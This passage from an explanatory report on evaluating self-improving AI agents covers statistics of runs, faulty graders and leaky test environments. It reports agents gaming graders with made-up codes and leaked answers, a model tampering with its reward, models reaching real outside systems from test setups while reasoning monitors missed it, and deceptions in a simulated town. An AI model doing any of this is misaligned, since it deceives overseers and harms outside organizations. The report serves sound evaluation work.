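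Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found signs that memory makes the results of web-browsing agents vary more between runs. They ran two memory methods and an agent without memory three times each. On 180 tasks from a software-hosting site, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across 24 comparisons with the agent without memory, the standard deviation rose in 17 and fell in five. The individual figures are unreliable because each standard deviation comes from only three runs and both methods share the same baseline, but the overall pattern is consistent with memory increasing the variation.

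Other studies found little extra variation. *RRSI* (2026), which evolves agent harnesses under added restraints, repeated every learning run once. The two final scores differed by at most 1.8 points on one set of tasks and at most 0.6 on the other eight. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) repeated its whole learning process three times with a group of agents. On software tasks, the standard deviation was 1.6 points for the agents that learned and 1.8 for a group that did not. Some update rules may correct early mistakes instead of building on them. But two or three repeats can easily miss a rare failure. If one run in ten goes badly, three repeats will all go well 73 percent of the time.

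### Why the run is the independent unit

Testing one trained agent many times is different from repeating its training. Lin and colleagues took a skill document that SkillBoost had written in one EvoPathBench stream and compared it with the frozen agent 50 times on the same trading episode. The document scored 0.817 higher on average but lower in seven of the 50 comparisons, so a single comparison would have had about a one-in-seven chance of favoring the frozen agent. On an episode that differed more from the training episodes, the document did worse in 48 of 50 comparisons. These repeats describe one document well but give little evidence about the results of a new learning run, which would produce a different document.

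For a claim about a learning method, the independent unit is therefore the run and not the task. All the tests at a checkpoint use the same notes, so one bad note can cause many failures. Suppose each of R runs attempts the same m anchor tasks once. The variance of the average score is roughly

V_run/R + V_anchor/m + V_attempt/(R·m).

V_run measures how much runs differ in what the agent learned, V_anchor measures how much the anchors differ in difficulty, and V_attempt measures the remaining random variation in each attempt. Adding anchors shrinks the last two terms, but only adding runs shrinks the first.

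*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula without the V_run term, because its agents do not learn between tasks. Under a fixed budget, the formula favors many tasks with few attempts at each. In the paper's example, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent lower than 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks. For a learning agent, the same approach could lead an experimenter to test a single run on hundreds of tasks, which would show almost nothing about how another run would perform.

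The anchor term still matters for claims about new tasks. In *RRSI*, the choice of test tasks created more uncertainty than the choice of learning run. When two arms attempt the same anchors, most of the differences in difficulty cancel, but the result may not hold for other tasks.

### Working out the number of runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, a statistical test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so some splits will look different by chance. The test may also have treated many points on each learning curve as separate evidence. Five seeds per group were not enough to prevent a false conclusion here.

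Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to choose the number of seeds with a power calculation. Power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. If the score has standard deviation σ between runs and the difference of interest is Δ, each arm needs about

n = 2[(z_α + z_β)·σ/Δ]²

runs. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.842. With the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a 2-point gain takes nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points. At that level, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per arm and a 2-point gain needs 99.

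The formula assumes that the experimenter already knows σ, so the smallest run counts it gives are too low. With the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, it gives one run per agent for a 10-point difference, but one run is not enough to estimate σ.

Rule-breaking is a proportion, so its calculation is slightly different. In the invented experiment, the learner breaks the rules in 17 percent of tests and the governed learner in 9 percent. If p₁ and p₂ are these rates and p̄ is their average, the number of independent tests per arm is

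n = [z_α·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.17 and p₂ = 0.09, this gives 277 tests per arm. If the company ran 20 conduct anchors at the end of each run and all the results were independent, it would need 14 runs per arm.

They are not independent, though. Suppose that in one run in ten, the learner saves a note exempting familiar suppliers from approval and breaks the rules in 53 percent of tests. In the other runs, its rate is 13 percent. The average is still 17 percent, but tests from the same run now have a correlation of about 0.1. With m tests per run and a within-run correlation of ρ, the company must multiply the number of tests by

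1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 20 tests per run and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The company then needs 277 × 2.9, or about 803 tests, which takes 41 runs per arm. The table shows how the number of runs depends on the correlation and the number of anchors.

| Within-run correlation | Runs per arm with 10 anchors | Runs per arm with 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 41 | 28 |
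| 0.1 | 53 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 78 | 67 |

The company writes ten more conduct anchors than the ten it had planned, which saves 12 runs per arm. Adding more anchors beyond that has limited value, because at a correlation of 0.1 the company would need about 28 runs per arm even with unlimited anchors.

Few published studies use close to 41 runs. *RRSI* used two. Ye and colleagues used three, as did *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a study of self-improving harnesses, in its check on random seeds. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, reports three runs for two of its configurations. Yan and colleagues used three seeds for AgentStream, but each seed had its own task order, so the spread in results reflects task order as well as other randomness. Five seeds are common in reinforcement learning, and the studies of drift and safety discussed earlier used five. Störck and colleagues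 used ten.

With five runs per arm, the company would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting the difference between 17 and 9 percent. That chance would rise to 80 percent only if the ungoverned learner broke the rules in about 37 percent of tests. Five runs are therefore far too few to detect a moderate difference in conduct, though they can be enough to detect a large difference in skill.

Even 41 runs per arm are enough only to test whether the governor makes the learner safer. Testing whether it helps the learner more than it helps the frozen agent takes more runs, because the estimate of that 7-point interaction combines the errors of four arms. If the frozen agent's tests are independent and the learner's have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs about 59 runs in each arm.

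### Matching runs in pairs

Pairing can reduce the number of runs. Both arms of a pair get the same task order, drift times and labeled random numbers, so a run with unusually difficult suppliers is difficult for both. If the two arms' scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of r, the variance of their difference is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2r·σ₁·σ₂.

In the invented example, a correlation of 0.3 between paired runs from the two arms would reduce the requirement from about 40 pairs to 29. A high correlation between tests within the same run has the opposite effect, increasing the number of pairs needed.

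Sharing random numbers may save fewer runs in practice, because it controls the simulated suppliers but not the replies of a hosted model, and the two agents may behave less alike as they learn. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a small pilot, for example with ten seeds, to measure the standard deviation of the paired differences. The true standard deviation could plausibly be 1.8 times the pilot's estimate, in which case the company would need more than three times as many pairs as it had calculated. It should therefore plan for extra runs before it starts. Stopping as soon as the result becomes significant would raise the chance of a false finding.

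### Confidence intervals and bad runs

A confidence interval shows which values are reasonably consistent with the results. To calculate one for a learning method, the experimenter first averages the tests within each run and then treats each run as one observation. The usual 95 percent interval is

average ± t·(standard deviation between runs)/√R,

where t depends on the number of runs. It is 2.78 for five runs and close to 2 for 41.

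The choice of t can change the conclusion. *M⋆* (2026), which evolves a separate memory system for each kind of task, reports an average score of 0.421 on a conversation benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.042 over five runs. Four of the five runs beat the best existing method, which scored 0.373. With t = 2.78, the interval runs from 0.369 to 0.473 and just includes the existing method's score, but the large-sample value of 1.96 would have wrongly excluded it. The evidence is stronger on the other two benchmarks tested this way, where the whole interval lies above the best existing score.

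A significant result can also leave the size of an effect uncertain. If the purchasing company completes 41 runs per arm and finds the expected 8-point difference, the interval will still extend from about 2 to 14 points. The governor almost certainly helps, but the company cannot tell whether it prevents a small part of the rule-breaking or most of it.

These intervals work less well when a few runs are much worse than the rest. An alternative is resampling, which repeatedly draws runs at random from the results, with replacement, and recalculates the average each time. It must draw whole runs with all their tests, since drawing individual tests would again treat them as independent. With only a few runs, resampling doesn't help much either, because it can only reuse failures that have already happened.

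The average also hides bad runs, so the worst cases need separate reporting. If the harmful note appears in one run in ten, an experiment with five runs will miss it 59 percent of the time. With 41 runs, the chance falls to about 1 percent. An average over the worst tenth of cases, like the one in EvoPathBench, also needs enough runs, because a tenth of five runs is less than one. With 41 runs, the average would cover about four. Publishing every run also prevents experimenters from reporting only the best ones, a practice that *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* found was not unusual.

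Consistency within a run also matters. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that DeepSWE-preview, given five attempts at each task with one of the harnesses, solved 52.9 percent of tasks at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. Its average success rate was 34.4 percent. For a rule such as getting approval, the most useful of these measures is the share of anchors that the assistant passes every time, because a company needs the rule to hold on every order.

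### When nothing goes wrong

An agent that never breaks a rule during testing may still break it later. If the true violation rate is 1 percent, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. More generally, after n independent tests with no violations, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the violation rate is roughly 3/n, which is 1 percent for 300 tests.

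This rule requires independent tests. If the company gets its 300 tests from 15 runs with 20 anchors each, a harmful note that appears in 18 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in none of the 15 runs. To rule out harmful notes that appear in more than 1 percent of runs with the same confidence, the company would need about 300 runs without one, however many anchors each run includes.

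### What to pin and release

More runs can't correct for an unrecorded difference in the setup. Suppose one group tests a learning method with a basic harness, and another group tests a different method on the same model with a harness that also summarizes long conversations. If neither group describes its harness, readers may credit the second method with an advantage that came partly from the summaries.

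Harnesses can also change the gap between models, which repeated runs with a single harness cannot show. With a minimal harness, Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of tasks and DeepSWE-preview 31.4 percent. With R2E-Gym, the harness used to train DeepSWE-preview, the models solved 34.9 and 34.4 percent, respectively.

To let others repeat the experiment, the experimenter should fix the following items before the comparison and release them with the results:

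- the exact model version and its settings, including the temperature, rather than a product name that may later refer to a newer model;
- the starting harness, including all prompts, tools, time limits and rules for retrying failed calls;
- the simulator, the drift schedule, the list of tasks in order, and the random numbers or the code and seeds that generate them;
- the agent's saved state at every checkpoint, and the governor's instructions and decisions;
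- the logs of every run, including crashes and abandoned runs;
- the judge's model version, instructions and individual verdicts.

Sealed anchors need to stay private while in use, but the experimenter can publish a digital fingerprint of the task file at the start and the tasks themselves later. Others can then check that nobody changed the tasks after seeing the results.

Online services are harder to keep constant. Ye and colleagues had to drop tasks from one benchmark because website updates had made them invalid. Companies also retire hosted models, so outside researchers can no longer rerun experiments that depend on them. A provider may also change how it serves a model without changing the model's name. Running all the arms over the same period, in mixed order, keeps such a change from affecting only one of them. Repeating the main comparison with a model whose weights can be downloaded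 lets later researchers rerun that version after the hosted model is gone.

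## How can the benchmark itself mislead?

A fault in a benchmark affects every run, so adding runs only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Suppose the program that checks the hypothetical purchasing assistant's import forms accepts any product code, even a made-up one. The company would overestimate how many forms were correct whether it completed 41 runs per arm or 400.

### Faulty graders

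A grader is the test program, language model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Graders can be wrong even after careful checking. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The agent sees the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI created the set in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of 138 audited problems. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair with a different name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description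 left out.

The audit covered only problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole set. That share is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the 500. If nobody could solve these from the description alone, the highest score possible without memorized answers would be about 84 percent. The best published score had reached 80.9 percent. Near that limit, a higher score may come from memorization, because a model trained on the original repair can pass tests that other models cannot. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text for some tasks.

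OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of these have tests so incomplete that an unfinished repair can pass. The best models passed 80.3 percent of all tasks, so if 30 percent are broken, these models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10 percent of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' past records instead of solving the problems.

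These faults matter more when an agent learns from the grader. Suppose neither the learning assistant nor the frozen one can find the correct product code for 30 percent of imports. The frozen assistant leaves the field blank and fails. The learner once enters a row of zeros, sees the form pass, and saves the zeros as a procedure. Its measured success on imports rises by 30 percentage points, although it files no more forms correctly. The update rule worked as designed, because it kept a change that raised the score. Applying a single correction to both scores would not help, just as it would not help with a judge that errs more on one agent than on the other.

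*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar cases from systems that automatically rewrite an agent's instructions. In one, a software error had labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The grader marked the agent's correct objection as a mistake, so the system deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In another, the system filled the agent's explanations with terms that the judge favored. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no better at finding problems. This report by one practitioner relies on small test sets and single runs, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

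Learning from faulty graders may also affect conduct on other tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In later simulations, the model attacked simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. The version from before this training misbehaved less. Anthropic chose the environments for their faults, so the experiment does not show what a few faulty tasks would do. But Anthropic had flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its regular training for problems that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

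Anchor tasks cannot detect this kind of adaptation if their grader shares the fault. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, express the problem as

expected measured gain = expected true gain + λ × expected change in bias.

The bias is how many points the grader used for learning overrates the agent by, and λ is the share of this bias carried over to the grader used for testing. For the assistant that enters zeros, the true gain is 0 and the bias grows by 30 points. The import anchors would show a gain of 30 points if λ were 1, 15 if it were 0.5, and none if it were 0. Using a different language model as the second judge does not guarantee a low λ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while their hidden accuracy stayed the same, and judges from other model families accepted the false answers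 too.

The company therefore needs a separate grader for its anchors, such as one that compares each product code with a list of correct codes. Before the experiment, it should test every grader on several correct solutions, including unusual ones, and several wrong ones. During the experiment, people should check a sample of passes as well as failures. This takes a lot of work. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each problem in its first audit and five review each flagged task in its second. *VeriEvolve* (2026) notes that writing checks by hand for another benchmark took experts several hours per task. At four hours each, the company's 30 skill anchors and 20 conduct anchors would take 200 hours to prepare.

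### Deciding how to score cheating

Even with a reliable way to detect cheating, the experimenter must decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

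| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these estimates a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for finding loopholes. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

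The choice can also reverse a comparison. In a hypothetical version of the purchasing company's results, the learner succeeds on 65 of 100 tasks but cheats on 12 of them, while the frozen assistant succeeds on 55 and cheats on one.

| Treatment of cheating | Learner | Frozen assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 53% | 54% |
| Discarded | 60.2% | 54.5% |
| Counts as success | 65% | 55% |

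If the company chose its rule for handling cheating after seeing these results, it could report that learning had helped a lot or not at all. It should decide before the first run what counts as cheating, how to score it, and who judges unclear cases. A reasonable rule is to count cheating as a failure on the skill measure and a violation on the conduct measure, and to publish the number of cheating cases so that readers can apply a different rule.

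A learning agent can keep using what it learned from cheating even after the score is discarded. If the assistant enters a made-up code on task 30 and saves the trick, it may use it on every later import. Fixing the grader at task 80 would mean that earlier and later tasks in the same run were graded differently. The cleanest remedy is to fix the grader and start again, which could mean repeating 41 runs in each arm. Running a short pilot first and having people read the logs takes much less work.

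Some cheating can be recognized from the scores. In Wahi's early tests, agents found saved copies of the correct answers and passed all 47 cases in a set of contract reviews. The same agent passed 68.1 percent in a clean environment. The perfect score revealed the cheating because one answer key mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary period as a serious violation, which no honest reviewer would have done. Wahi now plants one such case in each test set. This takes little effort, but it detects only leaked answers and would miss the made-up product codes. The agent should also be able to finish the planted case normally and have its answer marked wrong, because Anthropic warns that agents given a task they cannot complete often look for solutions outside the task's intended scope.

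### Tuning to the same test

A sound benchmark can still mislead when developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions of an agent, because the best score is usually partly lucky, as it is when a governor selects edits by their anchor scores. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of the purchasing assistant's instructions, and each gives it a 70 percent chance of completing any of 50 test tasks. Each version's score has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best version should score about

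70 + 1.87 × 6.5 ≈ 82 percent.

On new tasks, it would average 70 percent, like the other 19. The table shows how the expected false gain depends on the number of versions and tasks.

| Equally good versions | False gain with 50 tasks | False gain with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.1 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 16.3 points | 5.1 points |

The false gain can look like steady progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a process that tests new versions one at a time and keeps each one that beats the highest score so far. If none of N new versions is any better than the original, the expected number of accepted changes is

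1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

If 25 versions of an agent are tested and none is really better than the others, a chart of the best score so far would still show about three improvements (2.9 on average). This assumes that the errors are independent, but versions of the same agent often fail the same tasks, which usually makes the false gain smaller.

Developers can also fit an agent to peculiarities of the test tasks, which averaging over more attempts would not reveal. Wahi adjusted a judge of code quality until it agreed with the reference labels on 80 percent of a 15-item subset, but it agreed on only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tests for this problem by optimizing an agent on one group of tasks and then introducing a second. The instruction-rewriting method GEPA made strong gains on the first group but showed weak or negative transfer when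 the second was introduced.

Held-out tasks will not expose a shortcut that works throughout the benchmark. If every simulated supplier puts the final price on the last line of its quote, an assistant that always copies the last line will also pass new tasks from the same simulator. *Bad Genius* (2026) therefore proposes changing features of the test procedure as well as holding out tasks. The company could move the price to another line and see how much of the assistant's gain disappears. It would have to write and check the new quotes carefully, because a more confusing layout could also lower the score of an assistant that doesn't use the shortcut.

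Many studies, but far from all, report results on tasks never used for selection. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that the system's improvements are supposed to help it improve further. They found such results in 60 percent of the studies, but in 45 percent of a smaller random sample coded by humans. The lower figure is probably more reliable, because an AI assistant proposed most of the codes for the full set and often disagreed with the final human decisions in the sample.

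The simplest remedy is to seal a set of tasks, like the anchors described earlier, until development has ended. Small benchmarks rarely have enough tasks for this. Wahi divided 100 cases into 81 for development and 19 for testing. After optimization, scores rose by 11.1 points on the development cases and 10.5 points on the test cases. The test gain is only two more correct answers, though Wahi regards the result as good evidence that the improvement carried over. In most of the other test sets, the held-out part had just four to eight cases.

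Developers can also repeat the whole tuning process with shuffled feedback, from which nothing useful can be learned. Any gain that still appears is an estimate of the false gain, but this control takes about as many resources as the original process. A stricter rule for accepting changes can help too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that one such rule, REUSE, reduced the share of false acceptances in its developers' experiments from as much as 20.7 percent to zero. However, stricter rules need more test attempts or reject more real improvements. Whatever method developers use, they should record how many versions they tested and how often they looked at the results.

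### One combined score

Benchmarks often combine several measures into one number to rank agents, so the ranking depends on how the measures are weighted. The table uses the invented company's results for three governors, with the added assumption that forgetting is 3 points under the selective governor.

| Governor | Task success | Forgetting | Rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 4.7 points | 17% |
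| Selective | 62% | 3 points | 9% |
| Blocks every edit | 55% | 0 points | 4% |

Let the combined score be

w₁ × success + w₂ × (100 − forgetting) + w₃ × (100 − rule-breaking),

with weights that sum to 1. Three plausible sets of weights produce three different winners.

| Weights on skill, forgetting and conduct | None | Selective | Blocks every edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | **69.8** | 68.4 | 63.6 |
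| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 73.4 | **74.2** | 71.8 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 83.1 | 87.0 | **89.0** |

The last row ranks the governors in the reverse order of the first, although the assistants have not changed. The weights in the first row also let one extra point of task success make up for eight extra points of rule-breaking, a trade-off few companies would knowingly accept. The formula counts forgetting twice, because an assistant that forgets how to handle returns already has a lower final success rate.

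*EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents at several stages as they gain tools and skills. It found that combined results can hide failures to adapt and failures to keep earlier abilities, which need different fixes.

A benchmark should therefore report skill, forgetting and conduct separately, each with its own confidence interval. This makes it harder to name a winner and creates more chances for a false positive. With three independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 percent. Experimenters can reduce this risk by choosing the main comparison in advance and correcting for the others. If a competition needs a single ranking, its organizers should publish the weights beforehand and the separate scores afterwards.

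### When the simulation leaks

An agent under test can do real damage if its simulated environment is connected to real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models did not need to break out, because a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the mistake until the review. In August, the UK AI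 Security Institute reported another incident, in which it had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access.

A leak also spoils the experiment. The experimenter can reset the simulator between runs but not the internet, so different arms may face different conditions. A learning agent may save what it found outside the simulator and use it in later tasks. If the purchasing assistant sent a test order to a real supplier, the supplier might ship the goods, and its reply could end up in the assistant's notes.

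Isolation needs several layers because any one can fail. Anthropic concluded it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. It now recommends that cybersecurity tests have no internet access by default, that testers confirm the isolation before every evaluation, and that the instructions say what is in and out of scope. The instructions should forbid internet access instead of claiming that none exists, because that claim may be false. The purchasing company should also keep real payment details and supplier accounts out of the simulator, and check that its fictional suppliers do not share names with real ones.

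A search of logs is reassuring only if the logs are complete. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed that its first review had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. The logs should record network activity and be stored where the agent cannot change them. An agent's written reasoning is not enough on its own. Anthropic first said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but later said that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. In a check on past incidents, monitors that read this reasoning would have missed the most worrying one, because the model argued that its environment was a simulation.

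A stopping rule specifies when a run must end and what happens afterwards. A live monitor should end the run and alert a person as soon as the agent goes outside the permitted scope. The company must also decide in advance how to score the interrupted run. Suppose 4 of the learner's 41 runs end this way. If the company discarded them, it could conclude from the other 37 that the learner never leaves the simulation. It should therefore count all four as serious violations. After repairing the environment, it should start new runs from the original agent, since a later checkpoint may contain information from outside the simulation.

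These precautions can delay research considerably. Anthropic suspended its outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models while it added protections, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. Another drawback for the purchasing company is that an isolated assistant cannot reach real websites or suppliers, so it has to practice on simplified copies.

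## Do results carry over from the simulation to deployment?

A simulated score is useful to an operator only if agents that do better in simulation also do better at real work. Researchers disagree about which kind of simulation makes this more likely. Some favor controlled task streams, where a drift schedule fixes what changes and when. If the hypothetical purchasing assistant starts failing imports at task 76, the company knows that the customs form changed there and nothing else did. Others favor open-ended worlds, which run without resets and change partly because of what the agent does. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) argues that hand-made task switches mostly represent abrupt changes from outside, while many real environments change gradually through the agent's interaction with them.

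### A world larger than the agent

The case for open worlds rests partly on the big-world hypothesis (Javed and Sutton, 2024). *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the idea that the world is much larger than any agent in it, so an agent can only approximate the world. The world then appears to the agent to change even if its laws never do.

Suppose each of 10,000 suppliers follows a fixed seasonal pattern of prices, but the assistant's notes have room for only 100 suppliers. With unlimited notes, the assistant could learn every pattern once and never update it. Because its notes are limited, it must keep replacing old ones as its business moves from supplier to supplier, and it will keep encountering prices it did not predict.

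In many benchmarks, the agent is larger than the environment it is tested in. Tang and colleagues point out that a standard collection of Atari games needs 128 bytes of working memory and 4 kilobytes of program storage, while a well-known network that plays them has over 1.7 million learned parameters.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the usual way of making synthetic benchmarks, which is to alter an ordinary dataset at intervals. In Permuted MNIST, for example, a network learns to recognize handwritten digits, and each new task shuffles the pixels of every image in a new way. Such changes are abrupt and unlike anything in practice. They would surprise even an agent with a perfect memory, because nothing in the past reveals the next shuffle. In a big world, by contrast, things can look new to an agent simply because its capacity is limited.

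They propose two criteria for a better simulator. One is that extra capacity should always help. If c is the amount of information about the past that the agent can hold, the error of the best possible agent should shrink roughly as

L(c) ∝ 1/cᵏ,

for some positive k. With k = 1, ten times the capacity always cuts the error to a tenth. If the error shrank exponentially instead, as e⁻ᶜ, going from 10 to 20 units of capacity would cut it by a factor of about 22,000, and a slightly larger agent would have almost nothing left to learn. The other criterion is that the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning.

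Kumar and colleagues also object to forgetting scores that reward an agent for remembering everything. They divide an agent's prediction error into forgetting and "implasticity," a failure to take in useful new information. They count lost information as forgetting only if it would have helped to predict the future. If the purchasing assistant drops its notes on a supplier it will never use again, an anchor about that supplier would record a loss, but their measure would not. The company could therefore weight its skill anchors by how often it expects each kind of order. It should not weight its conduct anchors this way, since the approval rule may matter most for a large order that comes once a year.

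These criteria concern prediction without rules or a governor. A purchasing department also may not be a big world, and the company can get some indication of whether it is by doubling the space for the assistant's notes. If the score stops rising once the notes can hold a few dozen procedures, a controlled stream probably captures most of what the assistant has to learn.

### Two game worlds

Mohamed and colleagues built AgarCL, an open-ended world based on the online game Agar.io. The agent controls a round cell that grows by absorbing pellets and smaller cells, and it must avoid larger ones. As it grows, its view widens and it slows down:

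speed = 100 / mass^0.439.

A cell with a mass of 1,000 moves about a fifth as fast as a new cell with a mass of 25. When an opponent eats the agent, the agent starts again at 25, but the world does not reset and the opponent keeps the mass it gained. The rules and the opponents' programmed strategies stay the same, so the changes the agent faces come from play.

The researchers trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms on the full game: deep Q-networks (DQN), soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimization (PPO). None learned an effective strategy in 160 million frames, averaged over ten runs. PPO learned a reasonable strategy in an easier version with about twice as many pellets, which reappeared five times as often. Copies frozen after 32 million and 48 million steps did well at first but eventually collapsed. With four opponents instead of eight, a frozen copy did not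 decline in this way, so whether an environment requires continual learning can depend on a single setting.

Ordinary PPO never stopped learning in the same easier version, but it also began to decline before 100 million frames. The collapse is therefore not proof that more learning would have prevented it.

Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025) added three continual learning methods to PPO: Shrink and Perturb, ReDo and Continual Backpropagation. All three aim to keep a network able to learn. In the preprint, they performed about as well as PPO alone. In the published version, they avoided PPO's late decline and tended to score higher, though scores varied widely between runs. None performed strongly in either version, and there was little sign of learning at the harder setting.

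AgarCL also gives direct evidence that success in a controlled test may not carry over to a more open one. In the simplest of its practice games, the agent collects pellets along a square path. Mohamed and colleagues found that all three standard algorithms matched a human player when the game restarted every 500 steps. Without restarts, no algorithm succeeded on any of the square-path games, even after the researchers retuned each one. An agent that wandered off the path could not find its way back, a weakness that the restarts had hidden.

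However, an open world can be so hard that testing agents in it reveals little about learning. If an agent never learns a skill, researchers cannot test whether it forgets that skill, and if every method fails, they cannot rank the methods. Results from the full game do not show whether an agent failed because it explored badly, lost the ability to learn or could not connect its actions to distant rewards. Training is also slow, with soft actor-critic taking more than seven days on one machine.

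Tang and colleagues designed Forager to make such experiments less computationally demanding and easier to interpret. The agent walks around a grid that wraps at the edges, sees only nearby squares, and collects mushrooms with different rewards. The program can run up to 100,000 frames per second. In one experiment, the grid has two regions with mushrooms of the same colors. Every 250,000 steps, an unannounced change alters which region is worth visiting and which color the agent should collect there.

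Over 30 runs, PPO became steadily worse as the changes continued, while DQN declined slightly. Both did even worse when the researchers stopped their learning halfway, after 5 million steps. Some methods for preserving the ability to learn helped, but the best learning agent was a version of PPO with a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary of the past from step to step. It performed nearly as well as a search program that could see the entire grid. It did much worse when its learning was stopped, so it relied on continued learning as well as memory.

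A harder version of Forager changes in response to the agent. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and a new one with a different color and reward replaces it. All versions of PPO stopped improving early and stayed well below the search programs. But the search programs had access to the current rewards, so part of the gap comes from this extra information.

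Some results held in both games, and others did not. Shrink and Perturb reduced PPO's decline in both. Memory made a large difference in Forager, but Mohamed and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding a different kind of recurrent network to PPO in AgarCL's practice games. A company that used one of these simulators to choose a learning method could make the wrong choice for the other, and an office differs more from either game than the games differ from each other.

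Tang and colleagues tuned most of their agents on only a tenth of the run. This practice is worth copying because a deployed agent has no known end date, so nobody can tune its settings to its whole working life. If the purchasing company instead tried many settings on all 150 tasks and kept the best, the assistant would have an advantage in simulation that it could not have in deployment.

### A simulated society

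The simulated town in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to how language-model agents work, but far less controlled. Emergence AI, the researchers' employer, built the town, which has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Agents keep a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. They must earn energy to survive, and they can vote on new rules, which pass with 70 percent approval. The main experiment ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days, all with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four worlds each used a different language model, and the fifth mixed all four.

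The table combines figures from the paper and from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's earlier account. Crimes are punches, thefts and arson. The last column counts deceptions that the researchers confirmed from the simulation's records.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
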